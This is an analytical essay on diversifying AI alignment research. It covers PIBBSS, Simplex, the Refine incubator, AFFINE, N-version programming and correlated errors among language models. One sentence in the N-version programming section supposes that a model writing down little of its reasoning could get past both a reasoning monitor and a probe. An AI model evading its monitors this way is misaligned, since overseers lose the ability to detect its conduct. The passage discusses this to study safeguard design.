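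Larger grants followed Open Philanthropy's earlier grant of $239,000 for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three more, totalling $1,686,290. The Cooperative AI Foundation also paid for up to six places in the 2025 fellowship for research on cooperation between AI systems. PIBBSS offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant. Referral payments are a cheap way to reach more people, but they work best among people who already know someone in the programme's network.

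The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence and keeps the old name for the fellowship. It held the 2026 summer programme in London, and its first winter cohort, of about 20 researchers, is due to meet in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni when it announced the winter programme. It still invites political and economic theorists, and has added the humanities more broadly. It has not published as detailed a retrospective on the cohorts since 2024 as it did on the first three, so outsiders cannot tell whether social scientists joined them.

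### Why the head of a rival programme gave money

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024, the smallest amount its appeal could accept, and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He considered MATS's mix of research the better strategy overall. But MATS and the AI companies already supported that mix, while PIBBSS supported basic research that existing institutions neglected. He thought such research was unlikely to succeed but could be critical if alignment proved much harder than he expected.

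He also thought PIBBSS was better placed than MATS to develop "connectors" between theory and experiment. MATS lasts ten weeks and picks trainees to suit its mentors, while developing a connector ideally takes one to two years. But the PIBBSS fellowship is only a few weeks longer than MATS. The argument better fits PIBBSS's affiliate programme, which since January 2024 has supported a few researchers for six months or more while they develop their own ideas.

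A commenter doubted that basic research would help even in Kidd's pessimistic scenarios. The commenter argued that if AI abilities grow slowly, easier methods will probably be enough, and if they grow suddenly, companies will use those methods anyway and fail. Kidd answered that theoretical work could help people check alignment research done by AI systems, perhaps during a pause in development. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for basic research, but would wait until a pause looked likely before investing in work that takes so long to produce results. However, nobody can train theorists quickly once a pause begins.

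Kidd admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and he counted PIBBSS among them. His grant is therefore evidence of the organisation's reputation and of a gap in the field, but little evidence of the quality of the projects. He also urged PIBBSS to publish how it chose applicants and research directions and to ask for criticism. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that PIBBSS didn't do this very well.

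### Absorbed, or better informed?

Kidd worried most that PIBBSS might be drifting from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability. He pointed out that this shift could attract more funding, because the large funders had moved towards applied research. If PIBBSS was drifting this way, people were arriving with questions from their own sciences and leaving to work on the insiders' existing agenda.

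Ammann, who had stepped down as leader by then, gave a different explanation. After two years she hadn't been entirely happy with the programme's concrete results. She had seen many attractive theories lead nowhere because the researchers developing them couldn't tell whether they were making progress. Experiments on real systems could force researchers to turn a vague idea into a prediction. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, added that today's models were imperfect stand-ins for future ones but arguably closer to them than brains or ant colonies are. Adam Scholl, another commenter, wondered whether a programme that valued quick feedback would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Teixeira thought it would, and suspected that Carnot and Shannon had learned a lot from the industrial technology of their day.

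Both explanations predict more work on current AI, so the trend alone can't decide between them. What the fellows did with the models can help. Six of the 12 projects in 2024 clearly dealt with language models. In one, Aron Vallinder took a question from outside alignment, about how cooperation evolves in human cultures, and studied it in groups of models. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, instead worked on sparse autoencoders, the network-mapping tools that many insiders were already using. He found that the features these tools identify occur together in patterns that challenged basic assumptions about the tools. Joining an established agenda didn't stop him from criticising it, though someone trained in machine learning might have found the same thing.

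The first cohort supports Ammann's explanation too. Its weakest area was the one in which fellows lacked machine-learning experience, so it made sense to teach them more machine learning. But a need for feedback explains only why fellows should run experiments, not why so many of those experiments should be about interpretability. The organisation's two-year postdoctoral posts, advertised for 2026, are all about the mathematics of interpretability. They bring in ideas from physics and geometry, but apply them to a problem alignment researchers had already chosen. Funding and the interests of available mentors may explain the focus on interpretability better than theoretical needs do.

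Ammann would have given empirical machine learning 10 to 15 per cent of the fellowship, and would have started to worry above 20. A recent mentor who worked on mechanistic interpretability suggested 10 to 20 per cent, because theorists and experimenters learn from each other at retreats. At least a quarter of the 2024 projects (three of 12) involved experiments on language models or their internals. But with so few projects, one more or less changes the share a lot, and Ammann may partly have meant fellows' backgrounds rather than their projects. A quota also wouldn't distinguish Vallinder's project from one that any insider could have proposed.

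PIBBSS could test for absorption using the reports it has asked fellows to write since 2023. Researchers from each fellow's own discipline could read the first and last reports, without knowing which was which, and say how much each depends on ideas from that discipline. If the last report depends less on them, the researchers could check whether an experiment had counted against the original idea, which would be learning, or whether the fellow had simply adopted the mentor's question, which would be absorption. The comparison should also include the original applications, because some fellows may change their question to please a mentor before writing the first report.

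### An outsiders' agenda that took hold

The best evidence against token inclusion is Simplex, a research organisation founded by two outsiders. Adam Shai was a neuroscientist who studied how rats' brains use expectations, and Paul Riechers was a theoretical physicist. Both knew computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how systems store and use information as they change. AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024) describes how Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, unexpectedly contacted Riechers to say that this theory was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy, because transformers, the networks behind language models, lack the internal loops that the theory seemed to need. Riechers changed his mind when he saw that the theory could describe how a model's expectations change as it reads a text.

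Suppose a machine has three hidden states and prints a letter at each step, and its current state affects which letter comes next. Someone predicting the letters can't see the state but can assign probabilities to the three states, such as 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Three probabilities that add up to 100 per cent can be drawn as one point in a triangle. Each new letter moves the point, and for some machines the points from all possible texts form an intricate fractal. Shai, Riechers and three co-authors calculated this shape and then trained a transformer on only the letters. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), they report finding the same shape in the network's internal activity. They had predicted the result before looking inside the model, which interpretability researchers can seldom do.

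Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, extended the idea to text from five independent machines with three-dimensional hidden states. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of states, but only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 to track each machine separately. The trained network used about ten. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found that transformers also keep separate track of agents that influence one another. When they replaced the network's belief about one agent with a different belief, its predictions changed almost exactly as they should under the theory. Nobody in this second group lists Simplex as an affiliation, but two of them had worked on Simplex's earlier paper, so this is only partly independent support.

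These experiments used small networks and artificial data. Simplex has acknowledged that the theory fits ideal predictors best, that real models are not ideal, and that the theory might not scale to the largest models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) examined whether models trained on ordinary text contain similar shapes, with money and computing resources from Simplex. Researchers are therefore pursuing the agenda, but it has not yet made a deployed model safer.

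Simplex's agenda also offers only some of the protection against the failure of existing methods that a funder might want from a different agenda. Simplex (2025) questions the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that a network's underlying features are independent directions, few of which are active at once. Points in a triangle can overlap in ways that a sparse autoencoder might misrepresent. But Simplex also uses linear probes to find its shapes, so its current experiments could miss anything that linear methods can't detect.

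PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit for the agenda. Shai was an affiliate, not a summer fellow, and a separate grant had paid for the start of the work. PIBBSS then supported him for several months and helped with the engineering, while Riechers learned machine learning at MATS. Shai and Riechers came with a developed theory and chose their own question, unlike the business researchers on BizTech's Platform C. Most summer fellows are in a weaker position. PIBBSS doesn't require them to bring a project, people who already know the programme screen the applications, and mentors have the final say on whom to accept. Applicants whose ideas interest no mentor are therefore unlikely to be accepted.

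### What the mentors gave up

An outsider who needs to learn both alignment and machine learning can take more of a mentor's time than a trainee who already knows one of them. PIBBSS reduced the demand on mentors by choosing more experienced people. One mentor in 2023 received pages of useful mathematics and philosophy each week for "very little effort from me". PIBBSS also thought that the fellows without mentors had done well, but it had been selective about whom it let work alone. In 2022 the fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure. Senior outsiders therefore take less of mentors' time than junior ones do, though they are harder to recruit and have more to lose by leaving their own fields.

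Money is a smaller concern. PIBBSS estimated in its funding appeal that one more fellow would cost about $30,000. At that price, 20 fellows cost $600,000, and if they produce 6 to 10 interesting projects, each project costs $60,000 to $100,000. The true cost is higher because the estimate leaves out some fixed costs, such as the one and a half full-time staff who organised the 2023 fellowship. Even at twice the price, a funder could afford several disappointing fellows for each one who starts a useful agenda.

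Outsiders can also become mentors. Shai and Riechers have supervised trainees at both MATS and PIBBSS, and MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* invites applicants to extend their theory. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician in the 2024 cohort, planned to direct his own students towards problems in interpretability. Each new mentor adds supervision that the field would otherwise have lacked, so a programme can make up for the mentoring time it uses, but only after some years and only if enough fellows stay. PIBBSS often mentions the alumni who took jobs at AI companies and government institutes. It would learn more about their influence by counting how many of the 73 now choose research questions for themselves or others, and how many of those questions came from outside alignment.

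## Recruiting original thinkers from familiar places: the Refine incubator

PIBBSS fellows bring ideas from another science, but most of them need a mentor who likes their question. In 2022 Adam Shimi tried to remove that condition with Refine, a three-month incubator where each participant would develop their own alignment agenda. He ran it at Conjecture, a company with offices in London. He wanted agendas that were radically different from existing ones, but by his own count at the end of the programme, none of the five participants had produced one.

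### An incubator without specialist mentors

Refine was for conceptual alignment research, the study of what the alignment problem is and what a solution would have to look like, which relies more on argument than on experiments. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi wanted more variety in this research because none of the existing approaches looked to him like a full solution. He also thought that difficult scientific discoveries had usually come from many partial views of a problem, and rarely from one genius. He hoped for more "productive mistakes", approaches that fail but give others something to build on.

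Shimi thought newcomers rarely tried anything very different because of how they entered the field. Programmes such as MATS taught by apprenticeship, so newcomers absorbed their mentors' basic picture of the problem and then found it hard to see it any other way. Many people also believed, wrongly in his view, that they had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or know machine learning before they could contribute. Those who started alone got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from researchers they hadn't met yet.

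Shimi therefore acted as a "generalist mentor" who could see the merits and faults of almost any approach but had no research topic to pass on to participants. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. For the next ten weeks they developed ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, strengths and limits with him. If they could see how to improve an idea, they went on to the questions it raised; otherwise they wrote it up and started on another. This also left specialist mentors free for other work.

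The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, paid for the programme, which ran from August to October. Stipends of about $3,000 a month for each of the five participants came to roughly $45,000, not including travel, housing or Shimi's time.

This design kept out established views less thoroughly than Shimi's argument required. Before the programme began, participants read posts by five well-known alignment researchers, and five such researchers had agreed to judge at least some of the results. John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger were in both groups. The participants also shared one mentor, who later wrote that the teaching was mostly feedback and discussion of two of his favourite concepts. Even a generalist mentor has assumptions, and five people who get all their feedback from him may come to share them.

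### What the five did next

Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) gives the results a few weeks after the programme ended. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5. PIBBSS judged its first cohort more favourably, but by a much easier standard, so the two verdicts aren't comparable.

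Shimi also listed benefits outside his target. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, became more productive and met many researchers. All the participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although some participants had already worked in alignment and other researchers were critical. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* (2022) lists posts including a proposal to treat AI safety like safety in engineering, another to tie a model's internal representations to human ones, and a newcomer's guide to the field.

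Tamsin Leake probably came closest to Refine's target. In *Orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, she announced a non-profit with its own mathematical agenda, QACI, which she hoped would work even for superintelligent AI. But she wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk, so the agenda belongs to an existing line of research.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel took charge of strategy and outreach at Timaeus, a new research organisation. According to *Announcing Timaeus*, it uses singular learning theory, a field of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to study how structure emerges in neural networks during training. Gietelink Oldenziel also contacted Simplex's Paul Riechers about computational mechanics.

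The other three moved towards evaluation, standards and training:

- Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to test models on sensitive topics such as bioterrorism without publishing the answers. The benchmark contains only a scrambled version of each answer, which a tester can compare with a scrambled version of the model's.
- Chin Ze Shen works on AI standards and threat models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*.
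- Linda Linsefors has helped run AI Safety Camp, which lets people try out roles in AI safety by working on projects together. She later took a break from organising it and stayed on as an adviser.

Not all of this is due to Refine, since some of the five were well established before they arrived. But Shimi made his count very early, and his target didn't account for people like Gietelink Oldenziel, who has helped bring attention to other people's unfamiliar theories. Diversifying a field may require people who can recognise promising outsiders as much as people who invent agendas.

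The target also measured how much an agenda differed from existing ones, but not how good it was. A useless agenda could have counted as a success if it was strange enough, and a large improvement to an existing agenda would have counted as a failure.

### Limits set by the advertising

Shimi's first explanation for the result was that he had advertised in the wrong places. He had used websites, Slack groups and Discord servers belonging to effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he concluded that there had been "no way" to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. He thought every training programme he knew of shared this weakness, including PIBBSS, which also had trouble attracting social scientists.

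Shimi sent his call for Refine applicants mostly to people already in the alignment community. But the call itself encouraged looking further afield. It retold a story about a juggler who took his best moves from a ballet and a flock of geese, and advised against looking to other jugglers for inspiration.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one in ten applicants from any background is good enough, and the selectors value variety so highly that they accept every good applicant from a distant field. If two people from such fields apply, the chance of getting at least one good one is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). If wider advertising raises their number to 20, the chance is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The selectors' standards and preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who applied.

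None of the five participants was British or American; four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. But two were already deeply involved in alignment, and two more had thought about it a great deal on their own. Refine's plan assumed that applicants would understand the problem well enough to care about it. Shimi wanted to protect newcomers from the assumptions that mentors pass on, but he looked for them on websites where they could already have picked up many of the same assumptions. Recruiting this way can produce nominal diversity, in which people differ in nationality or profession but learned what the problem is from the same sources.

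Familiar channels do reach some unusual people. Chin, for example, had spent more than a decade as a reservoir engineer in the oil and gas industry, where he worked on uncertainty and risk, and he used that experience in his post on engineering safety. But such people are less likely to see the advertisement, and a programme with five places can easily end up with none.

### Why the remedies conflict

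Shimi also blamed his selection and his teaching. He thought he should have insisted more strongly on four traits: wanting to do conceptual alignment research as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent work, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one. He also thought he should have begun the teaching with a quick tour of existing research, exercises in planning how research could lead to a solution, and practice at finding holes in models of alignment. Participants did come to understand the problem deeply, but he thought they could have done so sooner, and that he would then have spent less effort making their ideas relevant.

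These changes would make it harder to recruit people from further outside the field. A linguist who has never heard of alignment can't want to work on it as soon as possible, and her ideas would need more translation than those of someone who reads alignment forums. An overview of existing research would also expose her to the assumptions Refine was meant to keep at a distance. One compromise would be to ask newcomers to write down how they see the problem before they read anything, teach them the existing work, and then check which of their original ideas survived and why. But that would take time, and Refine had only 12 weeks.

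### How little five people can prove

An alignment researcher who later discussed Refine with Shimi considered it more of a success than he did. This researcher thought it harsh to count only new directions as successes, because very few people find one even when a programme does everything right, and those who succeed usually do so with variations on existing approaches. Another researcher suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to a promising direction. Both thought three months was too short. But a longer programme would have to be very good, because able people could lose more by spending a year in the wrong place.

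The arithmetic supports them. If each of the five participants independently had a 10 per cent chance of producing a radically different agenda, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them would produce one.

| Chance of success per participant | Chance that all five fail | Participants needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
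| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 45% | 5% | 6 |

The result is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 45 per cent or more, which nobody should have expected, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 10 per cent. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely before the programme should still give the higher one a probability of about 40 per cent after five failures. Yet a funder most needs to know which of the two rates is closer to the truth, because at 2 per cent a new agenda requires five times as many places as at 10 per cent.

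The participants' chances of success weren't independent, since all five had the same mentor, curriculum and deadline. A fault in any of these could have held everyone back, which makes five failures even less informative about what a different programme would achieve. Shimi had more evidence than the number of failures, because he had watched the participants work. But with one cohort and no comparison group, he couldn't tell how much each of his three explanations contributed.

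### Leaving the hard questions to others

Conjecture didn't plan a second cohort. Shimi thought that hitting his target would take much more effort, that MATS and PIBBSS now met much of the need, and that he had more important work to do. He had also come to doubt the target. He now thought the main difficulty was finding out what people must actually do to solve alignment and who is best suited to do it. A programme that creates new researchers and directions leaves these questions to the next generation.

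The strength of this objection depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of research to run a programme, and two of the participants become equally productive two years after it ends. If powerful AI arrives at that point, the field has lost a year of good research, but if it arrives two years later, the two participants have contributed four years of research to make up for the one lost. Shimi similarly thought that training others could be the right choice on a problem with a longer deadline.

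Time is only part of the objection. If nobody knows what kind of work would help, the new researchers won't know either, and more agendas can look like progress while everyone waits for someone else to work it out. Shimi had become suspicious of goals this far removed from solving the problem. The same suspicion should apply to any funder who reports how many new agendas a grant has created.

Shimi's case for stopping was partly personal, however. He led a small team at Conjecture that studied why alignment is hard and how to approach it, and he believed he was worse at field-building than nearly everyone else he knew who did it. He accepted that someone without a plan of their own might do well to pass the problem on to others. His reasoning also assumes that his own plan was good. If experienced researchers are wrong about what the field needs, pursuing their own answers will postpone the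 hard questions just as surely as passing them on would, and newcomers who see the problem differently may notice the mistake. This defence of field-building works only if the newcomers really do see the problem differently, so it depends on recruiting such people.

### AFFINE's second attempt

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in a Czech chateau in spring 2026, had a similar complaint about the field. *AFFINE a retrospective* argues that most programmes expect results within months, so newcomers have to accept an existing view of the problem to produce anything. AFFINE therefore asked for no research results. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) called it very likely that even a year-long fellowship after the seminar would yield no clearly promising research. The seminar aimed instead to produce people who understood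 the problem deeply.

The organisers welcomed applicants who knew nothing about AI safety, and planned to find them through their "extensive social networks" and paid recruitment services. One organiser admitted that recruitment was probably the least certain part of the plan. They also advertised in familiar places, posting *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* on the Effective Altruism Forum and *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* on an effective altruism opportunities board. Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, announced remote places after an influx of applications, though a large number of applicants can still be a narrow selection of people.

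AFFINE's admission criteria could narrow the pool of participants further. It wanted good team players who would care about saving the world if they thought human extinction was likely. Richard Ngo, who later became one of the mentors, objected that the first requirement might exclude some of the most interesting candidates. He thought the second would mainly select for the motives of effective altruists, which he believed made people worse at open-ended theory. An organiser replied that selfish motives were fine and that disagreeable truth-seekers and odd geniuses were welcome, but that the seminar needed nearly everyone to take the danger seriously. That may well improve the atmosphere, but it also excludes people who doubt the danger, who may be the most likely to question how the field describes it.

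Thirty people took part, most with a background in science, technology or mathematics. A few worked in governance or public communication. The organisers at first saw their inclusion as a flaw, but now want to include such people deliberately, because those participants found the seminar more useful than events on governance. The retrospective doesn't break the participants down by discipline or by how they heard of AFFINE, so readers can't tell whether the paid recruiters reached anyone the usual networks would have missed.

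AFFINE avoided Refine's dependence on one mentor by having 19, some of them visiting. Participants could also use an app to offer to explain topics to each other. Peer teaching saves mentors' time and makes people less likely to adopt one teacher's outlook. However, people who teach each other the same topics for a month can also come to think alike, and the organisers call what they built a "hivemind".

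Participants also found it hard to believe that nobody was judging their output. They kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted until, halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told them to stop. The organisers thought they finally got through by saying plainly that the seminar was for ambitious theory that nobody could finish in a month.

A month after the seminar, participants rated it 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers warn against giving these scores much weight, and Refine's results support that warning, since all its participants would have highly recommended it even though it scored 0 out of 5. The organisers would rather judge AFFINE by how far it freed people to think without worrying about output. They can't measure that, but believe they succeeded.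 Shimi's target for Refine was crude, but he could tell from it that he had failed.

AFFINE also has close ties to Refine's circle. Two of its three core organisers come from Leake's Orthogonal, and Linsefors was a mentor. AFFINE plans a second seminar for January 2027, and its next steps include working out how to build contacts with academics. To test their recruitment, the organisers could ask applicants to that seminar where they heard about it and, before any reading, have them describe how AI might go wrong and what a solution would need. Judges who didn't know where each applicant came from could then compare the answers. If people from the paid services or from universities gave much the same answers as people from the forums, wider advertising would have changed who applied without adding new ideas.

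## Independent teams that make the same mistakes: N-version programming

People can describe a problem in different words and still make the same mistakes. Comparing the AFFINE applicants' answers would show whether their descriptions differ, but finding shared mistakes requires seeing where each person's work fails. Software engineers have done this with N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's output, so a mistake in one version doesn't affect the result as long as most of the others get that input right.

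Engineers have also used pairs of programs, for example to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of a missile-defence system. The program had to check radar data against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss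 the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers could not alone explain why students made the same mistakes.

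Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the points could form an angle of zero but forgot that they could form one of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which an earlier research team had already used and debugged. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

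Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Two AI safeguards with different flaws could fail together in the same way. A model that writes down very little of its reasoning might get past both a monitor that reads the reasoning and a probe trained only on models that reason at length.

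Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also said they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities used methods close to the supporters' own, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

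They also pointed out that the critics' process reduced the variety it was meant to protect. One UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, partly so that the versions could be compared at each step. A funder who makes rival research teams report against identical milestones may reduce the variety of their work in the same way.

### Why isolation isn't enough

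Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programmers who never communicate should still be expected to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both fail on that particular input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

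chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real problem.

Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are so easy that nobody fails on them, and that half of all programmers fail on the remaining one. The average program then fails 0.5 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025 per cent of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25 per cent (0.01 × 0.5²), a hundred times as often. This happens even if neither programmer copies from the other, because the first program fails only on the hard input, and the second has an even chance of failing on it too.

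Eckhardt and Lee worked out what this means for majority voting. In one of their examples, where the average program fails twice in 10,000 inputs, a designer who assumes independence would expect five versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would take 17. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers fail on an input, a majority vote of three versions is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand is almost certain to be wrong. If most alignment researchers misunderstand a question, asking more of them will make the wrong answer look better supported.

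A later model, by Littlewood and Miller, is more encouraging for people who want to engineer diversity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that in this model a manager can assign different methods to different teams, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own set of hard inputs, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. In the example above, the two programs would never fail together if the second method's only hard input were a different one.

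So a funder who only keeps teams apart should expect their failures to be correlated. Giving the teams methods with different weak points may reduce that correlation, but it is hard to know the weak points in advance. Programmers can at least run many tests to find them, whereas nobody has a list of the situations in which interpretability or AI control will fail.

### Why several versions can still be worth having

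Knight and Leveson's result led many people, particularly in the United States, to reject N-version programming. Littlewood and colleagues think this went too far. When Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three from their 27 programs, a majority vote was about ten times as reliable on average as a single program. Other controlled experiments also found that combined systems did better on average, sometimes much better. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy but seldom eliminate it.

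An average is less useful to someone choosing a particular system, because some of the groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who could identify the best version would do better to use it alone, while one who couldn't might use a group as protection against picking a bad version. Alignment funders usually can't tell which approach is best.

A fair comparison must also consider what else the money could have bought. Testing tends to find a program's most frequent faults first, so each further month of testing improves the program less, and at some point the money may be better spent on a second version. Knight and Leveson complained that almost nobody had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as better testing or formal proofs. Isolating teams also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because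 they would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Research teams that stay apart to protect their independence may similarly miss a chance to learn that they are all working on the wrong question.

### Counting independent estimates

Correlation has a simple cost when people average several estimates, for instance of the probability that a safeguard will fail. If n estimates have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of

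n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. To see why, let each error have variance v. The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. If the errors are correlated, this becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. The formula gives the number of independent estimates that would have the same variance. Ten estimates with r = 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

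| Correlation between errors | 3 estimates are worth | 10 are worth | 100 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Any number of estimates with correlation r between them carries no more information than 1/r independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten estimates to 100 adds the equivalent of only about a fifth of an independent estimate. Keeping ten estimates but lowering the correlation to 0.3 adds almost a whole one.

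The formula assumes that all the estimates are equally accurate on average, that every pair is equally correlated, and that people take a simple average. It also leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. If ten forecasters all put every probability 20 points too low, that error won't appear in the correlation and averaging won't reduce it. The identity for group averages in the discussion of the Hong–Page model includes such a bias, but using it requires knowing the true answers.

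### Five agendas that need the same thing to be true

Research agendas usually succeed or fail instead of producing numbers to average. Suppose a funder supports five agendas, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

Now suppose that all five agendas depend on the same assumption, for example that networks represent concepts as directions in their activity, and that this assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.5), so a reviewer who assesses the proposals one at a time will see no difference. But the chance of at least one success is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19 per cent, the same as with two independent agendas.

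| Portfolio | At least one success | At least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent agendas | 41% | 8% |
| Five that share the assumption | 19% | 16% |
| Four that share it and one independent | 27% | 14% |
| One hundred that share it | 20% | 20% |

Replacing one of the five with an independent agenda raises the chance of a success from 19 to 27 per cent. The fifth agenda that relies on the shared assumption adds very little, because if the assumption holds, one of the other four will probably succeed anyway. An independent agenda would be a better fifth choice even if its chance of success were only 1 per cent. This is a much stronger argument for unfamiliar work than novelty is, but it applies only when the new agenda doesn't need the assumption.

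The last column shows that correlation isn't always bad. The five agendas that share an assumption are twice as likely as the independent ones to produce two or more successes. If the agendas are complements, so that a safe system needs two of them to work, a funder may prefer them to succeed together. Correlated failure does the most damage when the agendas are substitutes.

### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

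Nobody has measured how correlated the errors of different alignment agendas are, but researchers have measured this for the language models that many of those agendas use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average on HELM was 60 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

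Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, so models from competing companies may be becoming more alike as they improve. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Choosing these two because they had different developers would have added almost no diversity.

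The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people with nothing in common might well choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. For each question, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers coincide, then checks whether a given pair agrees more often than that.

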